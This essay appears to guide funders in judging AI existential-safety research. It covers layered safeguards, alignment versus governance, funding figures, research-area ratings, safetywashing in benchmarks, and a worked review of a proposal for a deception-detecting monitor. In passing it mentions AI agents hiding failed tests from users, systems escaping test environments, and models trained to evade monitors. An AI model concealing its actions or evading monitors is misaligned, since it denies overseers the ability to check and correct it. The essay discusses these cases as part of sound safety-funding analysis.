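Small disagreements about each layer grow quickly when multiplied. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and so gets a probability of doom 6,561 times smaller.

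Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of saving us can put the risk below 5 per cent only by also believing that alignment or oversight would work more than 75 per cent of the time if the plateaus failed. If the plateaus get only 40 per cent, that figure rises to about 92 per cent. The arithmetic doesn't show whether such confidence is justified, but an optimist who uses it has to explain where the confidence comes from, which is useful when a reviewer and an applicant disagree.

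The method works only if people use each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier layers have failed, and this condition is easy to forget. Suppose each of the four layers, considered alone, has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the layers are independent, the risk is 6.25 per cent. If each later layer has an 80 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 25.6 per cent. If a single cause defeats either all four layers or none, the risk is 50 per cent, the same as with one layer.

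There are good reasons to expect the layers to fail together. Competition between companies makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time for alignment and monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems in conflict with people would be harder to oversee, so if alignment fails, oversight is more likely to fail too. A funder who spreads money evenly across the layers may be buying much less protection than it seems, and might do better to fund work on a shared cause of failure.

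### When one safeguard weakens another

Success in one layer can also weaken another. In what Cappelen and colleagues call the Crucial Scenario, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research. By 2040 companies have built a more powerful system that gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the first system would have destroyed the city, but the shock might have led to a ban in time.

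For this reason they propose "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident leads to restrictions on dangerous research. This gives them some reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for harm afterwards over licences required before release, because licences prevent more accidents. They do not say that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident saves its victims and may barely change the chance of a ban.

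Accidents only sometimes stop or slow a technology. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship business, and the accident at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. To have a similar effect, an AI accident would have to be clearly the fault of the AI, and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could fix.

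Near misses offer a way out of this conflict, since the paper accepts that one might be enough to bring about a ban. If developers had to publish accounts of the disasters their safeguards prevented, the same safeguards could protect the city and provide evidence for restrictions. That seems a better use of money than choosing weaker laws in the hope that accidents will persuade people.

### Both needed, or either enough

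Two kinds of work are complements if each is worth more when the other succeeds, and substitutes if each is worth less. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose alignment succeeds with probability 0.6 and governance with probability 0.3, independently of each other.

| | Chance of a good outcome now | After adding 0.1 to governance | After adding 0.1 to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.18 | 0.24 (a gain of 0.06) | 0.21 (a gain of 0.03) |
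| Either enough | 0.72 | 0.76 (a gain of 0.04) | 0.79 (a gain of 0.07) |

If a good outcome requires both alignment and governance to succeed, improving governance helps more because it is more likely to fail. If success in either is enough, improving alignment helps more, because it matters when governance fails, and governance fails more often than alignment does.

A funder who does not know which case applies does better to improve the weaker part if the chance that both are needed is more than one half, and the stronger part if it is less. This holds whatever the two probabilities are, provided that an equal improvement in either costs the same. If adding 0.1 to governance cost three times as much, alignment would be the better buy even when both were needed.

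Alignment and governance also affect each other. If slowing the race gave alignment researchers more time, so that adding 0.1 to governance also added 0.05 to alignment, the gain from governance when both are needed would rise from 0.06 to 0.08. With Shulman's honest AI advisers, alignment would help governance. If adding 0.1 to alignment also added 0.05 to governance, the gain from alignment would rise from 0.03 to 0.065.

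Cappelen and colleagues' four layers are substitutes, since any one of them is enough for humanity to survive. That makes sense over thousands of years, because a permanent ban would make alignment unnecessary. Over the next few years, alignment and governance look more like complements. A temporary pause is useful mainly for what researchers learn during it, and one company's aligned system does not stop a rival from releasing a dangerous one. An organisation that considers only alignment, or only governance, has no reason to ask whether the two are substitutes or complements.

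### How technical work makes a rule harder to refuse

Technical and political work also overlap when companies say that something the public asks of them is impossible. Critch calls this kind of public pressure a "governance demand", with examples ranging from "AI technology should be fair" to "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". Meeting a consumer demand earns a company a sale, whereas meeting a governance demand also gives evidence that its rivals could do the same and may require the company to break with them.

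Legislators and professional bodies seldom adopt a rule that looks technically impossible. If the methods needed to comply are ten years of research away, large companies can easily argue, deliberately or not, that the rule is unreasonable. If the methods already exist, companies can still refuse, but less convincingly. Critch therefore wants computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions before they arrive. He thinks this is the most important work they can do for existential safety. He also warns them not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since that would make honest claims harder to believe.

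This explains why he gave fairness research a high score. Although a biased algorithm will not cause human extinction, fairness research responds to a demand that already exists, and so helps establish that society can make demands of AI companies at all.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build those tools. One signatory added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

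Inspection is another demand that people could prepare for. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies under independent supervision. The inspectors would look for security risks before deployment, such as a model escaping its test environment. Even one successful inspection would weaken the claim that rivals cannot inspect each other. Critch sits on the two-person board of the company that runs the fund's grant process, which may explain why the prize resembles his argument.

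*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar method in hiring. Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and the method works only for practices that recruits or customers care about. Critch's method can show that a rule is possible, but a company may still refuse to adopt it because it would cost money or make the company lose its lead.

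### The same research under four strategies

The tools researchers should prepare depend on what governments will do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four scenarios and list about 400 research questions relevant to them. They work at MIRI, which spent most of its history on technical alignment and began moving towards policy in 2023.

| Scenario | What governments do | Technical questions it raises |
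|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries together build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them | How can inspectors monitor chips? How much computing power does a frontier system need? |
| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere | Which safety research should AI systems do first? How would the project notice that it had become too dangerous? |
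| Light-Touch | Governments mostly leave private companies alone | How can companies protect their models and their algorithms from thieves? |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down by threatening to wreck rival projects | How much can rivals see? How long would a country need to make its own chips or build a data centre? |

Computer security is the clearest example of how strategy changes the technical work. Under Light-Touch or a National Project, better protection for models is useful because it keeps terrorists and rival states from getting them. Under the Threat of Sabotage, security has to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Making AI projects impossible to penetrate would therefore help in the first two scenarios but might upset the balance between rivals in the third.

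The timetable for alignment research changes too. A halt could give researchers decades to understand what they are building. A National Project would soon have to rely on AI systems for much of its safety research, so researchers would need to prepare the questions in advance and check whether the answers can be trusted.

Barnett and Scher favour the halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the Threat of Sabotage and high under the other two. The ratings are their own judgements and exclude the difficulty of achieving a halt, which they list separately as a drawback. The halt would look less safe if the ratings included the chance that governments never agree to it. Their case for building the "off switch" itself is stronger, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI work would also help against terrorism, and people who disagree about alignment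 could support it.

A funder who can't predict which scenario will occur might start with work that helps in several. Barnett and Scher list such projects separately, including forecasting what models will be able to do and tracking the world's stock of AI chips.

### Whether the line is in the wrong place

One participant in an online debate about the field's name objected to dividing the problem into "alignment" and "governance". Definitions of AI governance tend to suggest drafting treaties and regulations, but the participant thought that if anything saved the world, it would most likely be one exceptionally well-run organisation, possibly a company and probably not a government.

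On this view, the central danger is that artificial general intelligence will spread, because it is software and easy to copy, so the task is to limit who can build it. One way is a permanent worldwide ban on powerful chips outside a single shared project, which the participant considered impossible. Another is to use a different technology, such as computer emulations of human brains. A third is to use early AI systems to stop others from building dangerous ones. That would require choosing a task that would stop them, making a system capable enough to do it, and aligning the system well enough to avoid catastrophic side effects. Alignment is one part of this plan, and "governance" is a vague name for the rest.

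The objection is a strong one against any plan that ends with a single aligned system, because the plan must also deal with a careless rival that catches up six months later. But another participant replied that a team planning to act alone could make the race worse. It might convince itself that its system was safe, hear that a competitor was close, and launch too early. Barnett and Scher's National Project is a government-led version of acting alone, and they rate its risks of lost control, war and bad lock-in as high.

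The proposal still involves governance, because deciding who may use AI to stop everybody else is also a political question. "Alignment" and "governance" remain useful names for kinds of expertise, but they are less useful as headings for a plan, because a plan has to specify who will still be able to build dangerous AI once each part has succeeded.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

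The delay had technical causes, but competition probably affected its length. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Amodei's view of the urgency has changed. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, he said there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph" that a few people believed in. By September 2026, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. His reasoning is closer to the route to restrictions that Cappelen and colleagues call "sophisticated reflection" than to a response to an accident.

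The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

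Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he revised Amodei's proposed speed in the comparison to 85.

The argument about days stems from a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects researchers to need many years before they know with confidence how to align superintelligence. This technical judgement largely determines what kind of governance is necessary. If six months were enough, the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead. By Amodei's figures, a slowdown of one to two years would use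 up the American lead, and one of many years would certainly need an agreement with China.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

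The delay may matter more as a precedent. Amodei presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development. In Critch's terms, when a leading company waits six weeks, it becomes harder for others to call a short wait impossible. But a six-week wait is little evidence that any company could wait for years, and voluntary action is a poor substitute for a law because companies have weakened earlier pledges to pause.

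How Anthropic uses the six weeks also matters. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If they stay there after January, that could do more for safety than the six weeks themselves.

### How many people and how much money

A plan also has to fit the people and money available. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on other AI safety work, including governance research, advocacy and forecasting. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

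McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. He listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others. He found that the number of technical staff was growing by about 21 per cent a year and the number of other staff by about 30 per cent. If both rates have continued, there would have been roughly 750 technical and 650 other staff by September 2026.

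The true numbers are probably higher. Readers pointed out that McAleese had missed Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label, and one reader said his own centre at Berkeley had about 18 technical staff, not 10. McAleese also overcounted in places. A member of a Cambridge centre he credited with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. His technical list also gives Anthropic 40 people and OpenAI 15, so it provides little information about safety work inside the companies.

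The AI safety field is growing, but it may be falling behind work on capabilities. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guessed that the number of people making AI more capable rises by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If that number rises by 35 per cent and the number of technical safety researchers rises by 21 per cent, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls by about a tenth each year.

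Funding is growing much faster. The amounts in the next table come from Manifund, a funding platform that last updated its list of funders on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its budget for all catastrophic risks, not just AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate from its stated plans; it has published no list of these grants |
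| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page that it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published results of its main grant round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | A mixture of records and estimates |

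The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice, because several of these funders give to one another. The 2026 total also includes work on other risks, and much of it depends on plans that may change. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Even if the 2026 total is a third too high, funding has more than doubled in a year.

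People and good projects may therefore be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is advertising for founders to start new AI safety organisations, and offers between $200,000 and $2 million at the earliest stage and $20 million to $200 million or more to those that reach a large scale. The Future of Life Institute, however, has paused its "AI existential safety" doctoral fellowship and is not taking applications this autumn while it reassesses the programme.

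Manifund does not divide the totals between alignment and governance, so a funder who believes the two are complements can't tell from them which is short of money. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2025, but that figure also combines several kinds of work.

Organisations working on AI governance have a particular reason to care who funds them. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. TNW raises the concern that independent scrutiny of AI will come to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Coefficient Giving has tried to limit this problem by donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity by default,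 so that it does not profit from the policies it funds. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

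## Testing whether a research project serves existential safety

Funding for AI safety has more than doubled in a year, which gives researchers an incentive to describe their existing work as existential safety. Nobody has a reliable test of whether they are right, but several published procedures help. It makes sense for funders to start with one that takes a few minutes and save the harder questions for proposals that pass.

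### A rule for what counts

The Future of Life Institute counts two kinds of work as existential safety research. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research could prevent it. A paper arguing that the field has chosen the wrong problems qualifies. The second is technical work that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Examples include interpretability, giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattack.

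Work on smaller harms, such as car crashes or biased predictions of who will reoffend, does not automatically count as existential safety research, and neither does work that makes AI more competent in general. Either can count if the researchers have a coherent plan for generalising the results and applying them to existential risk. For example, teaching self-driving cars to brake for pedestrians would not count on its own, but it might if the team explained how its method for recognising unfamiliar situations would carry over to an AI system running a power grid, and proposed to test that.

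The institute does not define "coherent". A reviewer could reasonably expect an applicant to name a catastrophe, which step towards it the work would block, and who would have to use the results. The rule also sets no minimum chance of success. That is sensible for a first screening, since good research often fails, but it lets through hopeless projects as well as excellent ones that are unlikely to succeed.

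The rule has an obvious gap in governance research. A legal scholar's proposal for rival countries to inspect one another's data centres would not count as technical research unless somebody also built the inspection equipment. The scholar could try the category for analysis, but the institute's wording there covers which types of research would reduce the risk, not which laws or treaties would. Governance researchers will probably disguise their proposals or not apply. The institute may have intended this division, since it has run a separate fellowship for US-China governance. A funder with only one programme should change the rule, for example by adding research on laws, institutions and agreements that would reduce existential risk if people adopted them, and requiring the same kind of plan.

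### Critch's ratings of ten research areas

In 2020, Critch scored whole areas of research out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much new contributions would help existential safety, given that anyone can use them, including people who make the risk worse. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs, so a fashionable area can still be neglected.

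| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect he expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and companies responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
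| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Stop systems from treating people unfairly | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems from doing damage on the way to a goal | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the mathematics of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train AI systems that interact with one another | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
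| Robustness | Keep systems reliable when conditions change | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The low marks for helpfulness mostly go to research that companies need to sell things. Critch expected them to use preference learning to model consumers just well enough to make attractive products or get people to click on ads. Robustness research would let them release products sooner. Multi-agent research would help them run fleets of fast-moving machines, and even research on cooperation between machines might teach them to cooperate without us.

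Critch gave high marks to research that helps outsiders see or limit what developers do. Interpretability should make developers less likely to misjudge their own systems, but he thought its most important use might be helping rival countries and companies cooperate, which is easier when they can see how each other's AI works. On accountability, he compared AI laboratories with drug companies, which need permission to make synthetic viruses, have to follow standard safety procedures and must accept outside audits. An AI company in 2020 could build almost any algorithm in private, however dangerous. He hoped that researchers who disliked AI systems being black boxes would come to dislike secrecy in AI companies too.

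A funder choosing where to put an extra grant needs to consider both an area's helpfulness and its neglect. Multiplying the two scores gives a crude ranking, which Critch does not calculate himself. In 2020 accountability comes first with 56 and interpretability second with 48. On his forecasts for 2030 accountability still leads, with 40, but interpretability drops to 16, behind computational social choice, agent foundations and human-robot interaction. A funder who looks only at the 8 out of 10 Critch gave interpretability for helpfulness will therefore overrate it by his own standards.

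Critch says he made essentially no allowance for other researchers' opinions in his marks. One of those researchers, Daniel Filan, complained in the comments that Critch's post treats accountability as good by default. Regulators sometimes end up protecting established companies, and people often want to regulate activities they know little about. Filan still thought that existential safety would probably benefit if many more people could make demands of AI companies, since nearly everybody wants to survive. A reviewer should therefore ask who would be accountable to whom, and for what, before giving a proposal credit for accountability.

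### Questions about the project itself

A research area can score well and still contain useless or harmful projects. In *AI research considerations for human existential safety*, Critch and Krueger checked each research direction for side effects. A funder can apply the same check to individual projects by asking applicants how their success would be most likely to make things worse. The question takes little effort to ask, and the funder can learn something even if an applicant leaves it blank.

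*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contains a longer check, a form with 15 questions. The first questions are about how the work would reduce existential risk, including a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Researchers then tick boxes for possible weaknesses, such as results that depend on strong theoretical assumptions or a method that works only if people are reliable. The rest is mainly about whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI in general.

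To help with the opening questions, they break risk down as follows:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

The symbols show only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), move away from towns (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). If an AI system has escaped human control, the ability to cope may be zero, which is why prevention gets so much weight.

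Applicants do not have to show that their work fixes a particular failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, so a project can also help by making a safety feature cheaper, protecting whistleblowers or improving audits. Governance proposals can qualify on this basis, which the Future of Life Institute's rule does not offer, although the form is for machine learning researchers.

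One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's completed examples covers adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. The case for it is that a powerful AI system pursuing an imperfect measure of success will look for flaws in that measure, much as an attacker looks for flaws in an image classifier, so methods that defend the classifier might one day defend the measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick the box for competitive pressure because adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. Later in the form, they count these drawbacks in its favour, since a method that makes AI worse at ordinary tasks is unlikely to speed up AI development.

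Funders face a difficulty in choosing safety methods to support. If a method makes products better, companies will adopt it, but it may also hasten dangerous AI. If it makes products worse, it won't hasten dangerous AI, but companies will probably leave it out until a law requires it.

The form has weaknesses. One box covers efficiency, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, so nearly every project on language models has to tick it. Researchers also fill in the form for their own work, and one of the completed examples is for a paper that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to write. Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer should settle the matter. A funder using the form would do well to have someone with no stake in the answer judge how the project could hasten dangerous AI.

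### How safety work can bring danger forward

Well-meant projects go wrong mainly by making AI products usable sooner, which leads companies to deploy dangerous ones earlier. Critch applied this argument to alignment research as a whole. If alignment makes powerful systems ready for release earlier, governments have less time to negotiate treaties about them. He concluded that contributions to alignment generally do not help existential safety, except through what the researchers learn.

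In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) worries more about the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give people than about whether anyone can control it. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence might help someone discover a cheap way to kill most of humanity. Companies' safeguards would not prevent this for long, because armies and criminals can build or modify systems without them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

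Nielsen's main example of harmful alignment work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a safety technique. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and its success helped to start a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere in society.

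Christiano had already answered part of this in 2020, in the comments on Critch's post. He suspected that Critch was assuming that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. In that case, better robustness research brings the release forward without making the released product safer. But companies also care about other qualities, such as speed. If they release a product once its overall quality is high enough, better research also makes the released product more reliable.

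Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that reliability and speed both start at zero and speed improves by one point a year.

| When the company releases | If reliability improves by 1 point a year | If research raises that to 1.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 5 | After 5 years, with reliability 5 | After 3 years and 4 months, with reliability 5 |
| When reliability and speed add up to 10 | After 5 years, with reliability 5 | After 4 years, with reliability 6 |

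Critch accepted the description of his view and stood by it. He thought reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that one can treat it as the only factor. He recommended studying robustness and did not want anyone to suppress the research, but he expected it to do little directly for humanity's long-term prospects.

Companies have released chatbots that still make up facts, which suggests that they don't wait for reliability alone. Critch's assumption is more plausible for an AI system that controls aircraft or a power grid. Even in Christiano's version, the product arrives a year earlier. He shows that society gets some safety in exchange for the lost time, but not whether the exchange is a good one. That depends on what governments and researchers would have done with the year.

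Christiano's other objection is harder to answer. Critch wants to know whether an operation that was safe 1,000 times in controlled conditions will stay safe a million times as conditions change. Christiano pointed out that answering such questions is basically the aim of robustness research, which Critch scored 1 out of 10. Critch had noticed the connection, but he counted it toward the area's educational value.

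Nielsen's example of RLHF is good evidence that alignment research can help to sell AI, but his argument also depends on what companies would have released without RLHF, and how much later, which the example does not show. A grant-maker can still draw a more cautious conclusion. If companies would pay for a project anyway because it improves their products, a charitable grant adds little safety and may speed up AI development somewhat. The best candidates for grants are projects that mainly benefit people outside the companies, such as inspectors, because the market is least likely to pay for them.

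### Whether a safety score measures safety

Many applicants will promise to improve a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether such scores measure anything besides a model's capability in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination that best captures how the models differ. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

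A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means they are exactly reversed. Ren and colleagues arranged all the safety scores so that higher means safer, and counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
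|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with what users prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
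| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that is useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher safety scores and announce progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". It warns that researchers seeking grants face the same temptation.

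A property with a high correlation can still matter a great deal, as truthfulness does. But if larger models become more truthful anyway, a grant for truthfulness may achieve little that would not have happened without it. The negative correlations indicate problems that were getting worse as models improved, and working on those looks like a better use of charitable money.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy across chat models. It is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks when a model is very accurate, so it can improve even if calibration does not. A measure based only on the calibration error had a correlation of 20.1 per cent with accuracy. The Brier score is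 still useful for comparing two methods on the same model. More generally, a funder can ask applicants to hold the model fixed when they compare methods.

Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote *Safetywashing*, so it is not an independent check on what they argued in 2022. The paper also did not test interpretability, because interpretability had no well-established benchmarks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often agree only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

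Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on F1, the headline measure, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. F1 gives no direct credit for correctly labelling safe records. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 2π / (1 + π), and in R-Judge π is 0.527.

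Another test, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe because it is bad at the task. The small Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm but was the worst of 18 models at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that either test is invalid, since the two measure different things. They also found that an apparent trade-off between these two scores among seven models vanished when they looked at 18, which shows how easily small samples mislead.

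Reducing safety to a score is itself a problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats safety as dependent on users and circumstances as well as on the model. It gives the example that OpenAI's GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help to design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. Researchers who propose only to raise a safety score have therefore not yet explained how their work would make anyone safer.

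### How the 2020 ratings have aged

Critch's forecast for preference learning was good. He expected it to take off in the 2020s and 2030s as companies used it to make products that people want, and within a few years RLHF had made it central to chat products. By his measure, it is probably no longer neglected. Whether it deserved only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness depends on how chatbots would have developed without it. The MT-Bench figure gives him some support, since it shows that pleasing users and being capable are hard to tell apart. Christiano could answer that a model that ignores its users' wishes is not a safer starting point.

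Interpretability's score of 8 is harder to assess because it depends on who uses the results. Critch expected companies to invest in the area because developers would need it to improve their products, and he warned that he might lose enthusiasm for it if all the work served commercial or military aims.

A monitor that a company runs on its own models could still help its developers avoid misjudging them, which is one of Critch's reasons for the 8. It would do much less for cooperation between rivals, which he thought might be the most important use, because competitors would learn nothing from it. A funder today might keep the 8 for tools that outside inspectors can use and give something like a 5 to tools that only the developer will use. This split is a guess, but it follows Critch's reasons more closely than his original score does.

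### One proposal and two reviewers

Suppose a university team asks for $600,000 over two years to build a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activity and raises an alarm when the agent is hiding something from its user. The team would develop the monitor on openly available models and publish the results. Two careful reviewers, Ana and Ben, consider the proposal.

They start with the Future of Life Institute's rule. Ana passes the project because it is technical research on systems that deceive their overseers. Ben notices that the team's examples are small, such as an agent that conceals a failed software test. He regards this as work on lesser harms and wants a plan for extending it to a system that knows about the monitor and tries to avoid it. Both readings are fair, and the team can satisfy Ben by adding an experiment with some models trained to evade the monitor.

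Ana and Ben disagree further when they use Critch's ratings. Ana gives the project 7 for helpfulness because inspectors could use the monitor to check a company's claims. Ben gives it 4 because he expects AI companies to build and pay for such monitors for their own use.

When Ana and Ben fill in Hendrycks and Mazeika's form, both worry that the monitor relies on people. Suppose that an agent hides something in 1 per cent of its tasks, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of those cases but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest ones. In 10,000 tasks it would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Somebody would have to investigate all 585, and might soon stop checking. Ana thinks a second automatic check could remove most of the false alarms, while Ben wants to see that work first. Both answer the form's question about hastening dangerous AI by noting that a company might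 use the monitor to train more dependable agents and sell them sooner.

Their largest disagreement is about that last possibility. They write the net reduction in existential risk as

net reduction = R − T × Y

where R is the risk that monitors of this kind would remove, T is the number of years by which they would bring deployment forward, and Y is the risk that each extra year of preparation would have removed. Ana thinks monitors would remove 1 percentage point of risk and bring deployment forward by six months, and that a year of preparation is worth 0.6 points. Her net reduction is 0.7 points. Ben thinks monitors would remove only 0.5 points, because clever systems would learn to evade them. He expects deployment to come a full year sooner and values the year at 0.8 points, so for him the risk rises by 0.3 points. He would change his mind about the direction if he came to believe that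 deployment would move by less than seven and a half months.

The proposed experiment on evasion could bring two reviewers' estimates of R closer together. But nobody has a good way to measure T or Y, so two honest reviewers could still disagree for years.

They agree more easily on how the team should report its results. The team should compare the monitor with a program that always raises the alarm, report the false alarm rate separately, and use the same model when comparing methods. It should also check whether the monitor gets better or worse on more capable models, because a method that works only on weak models would be of little use against the systems that worry them.

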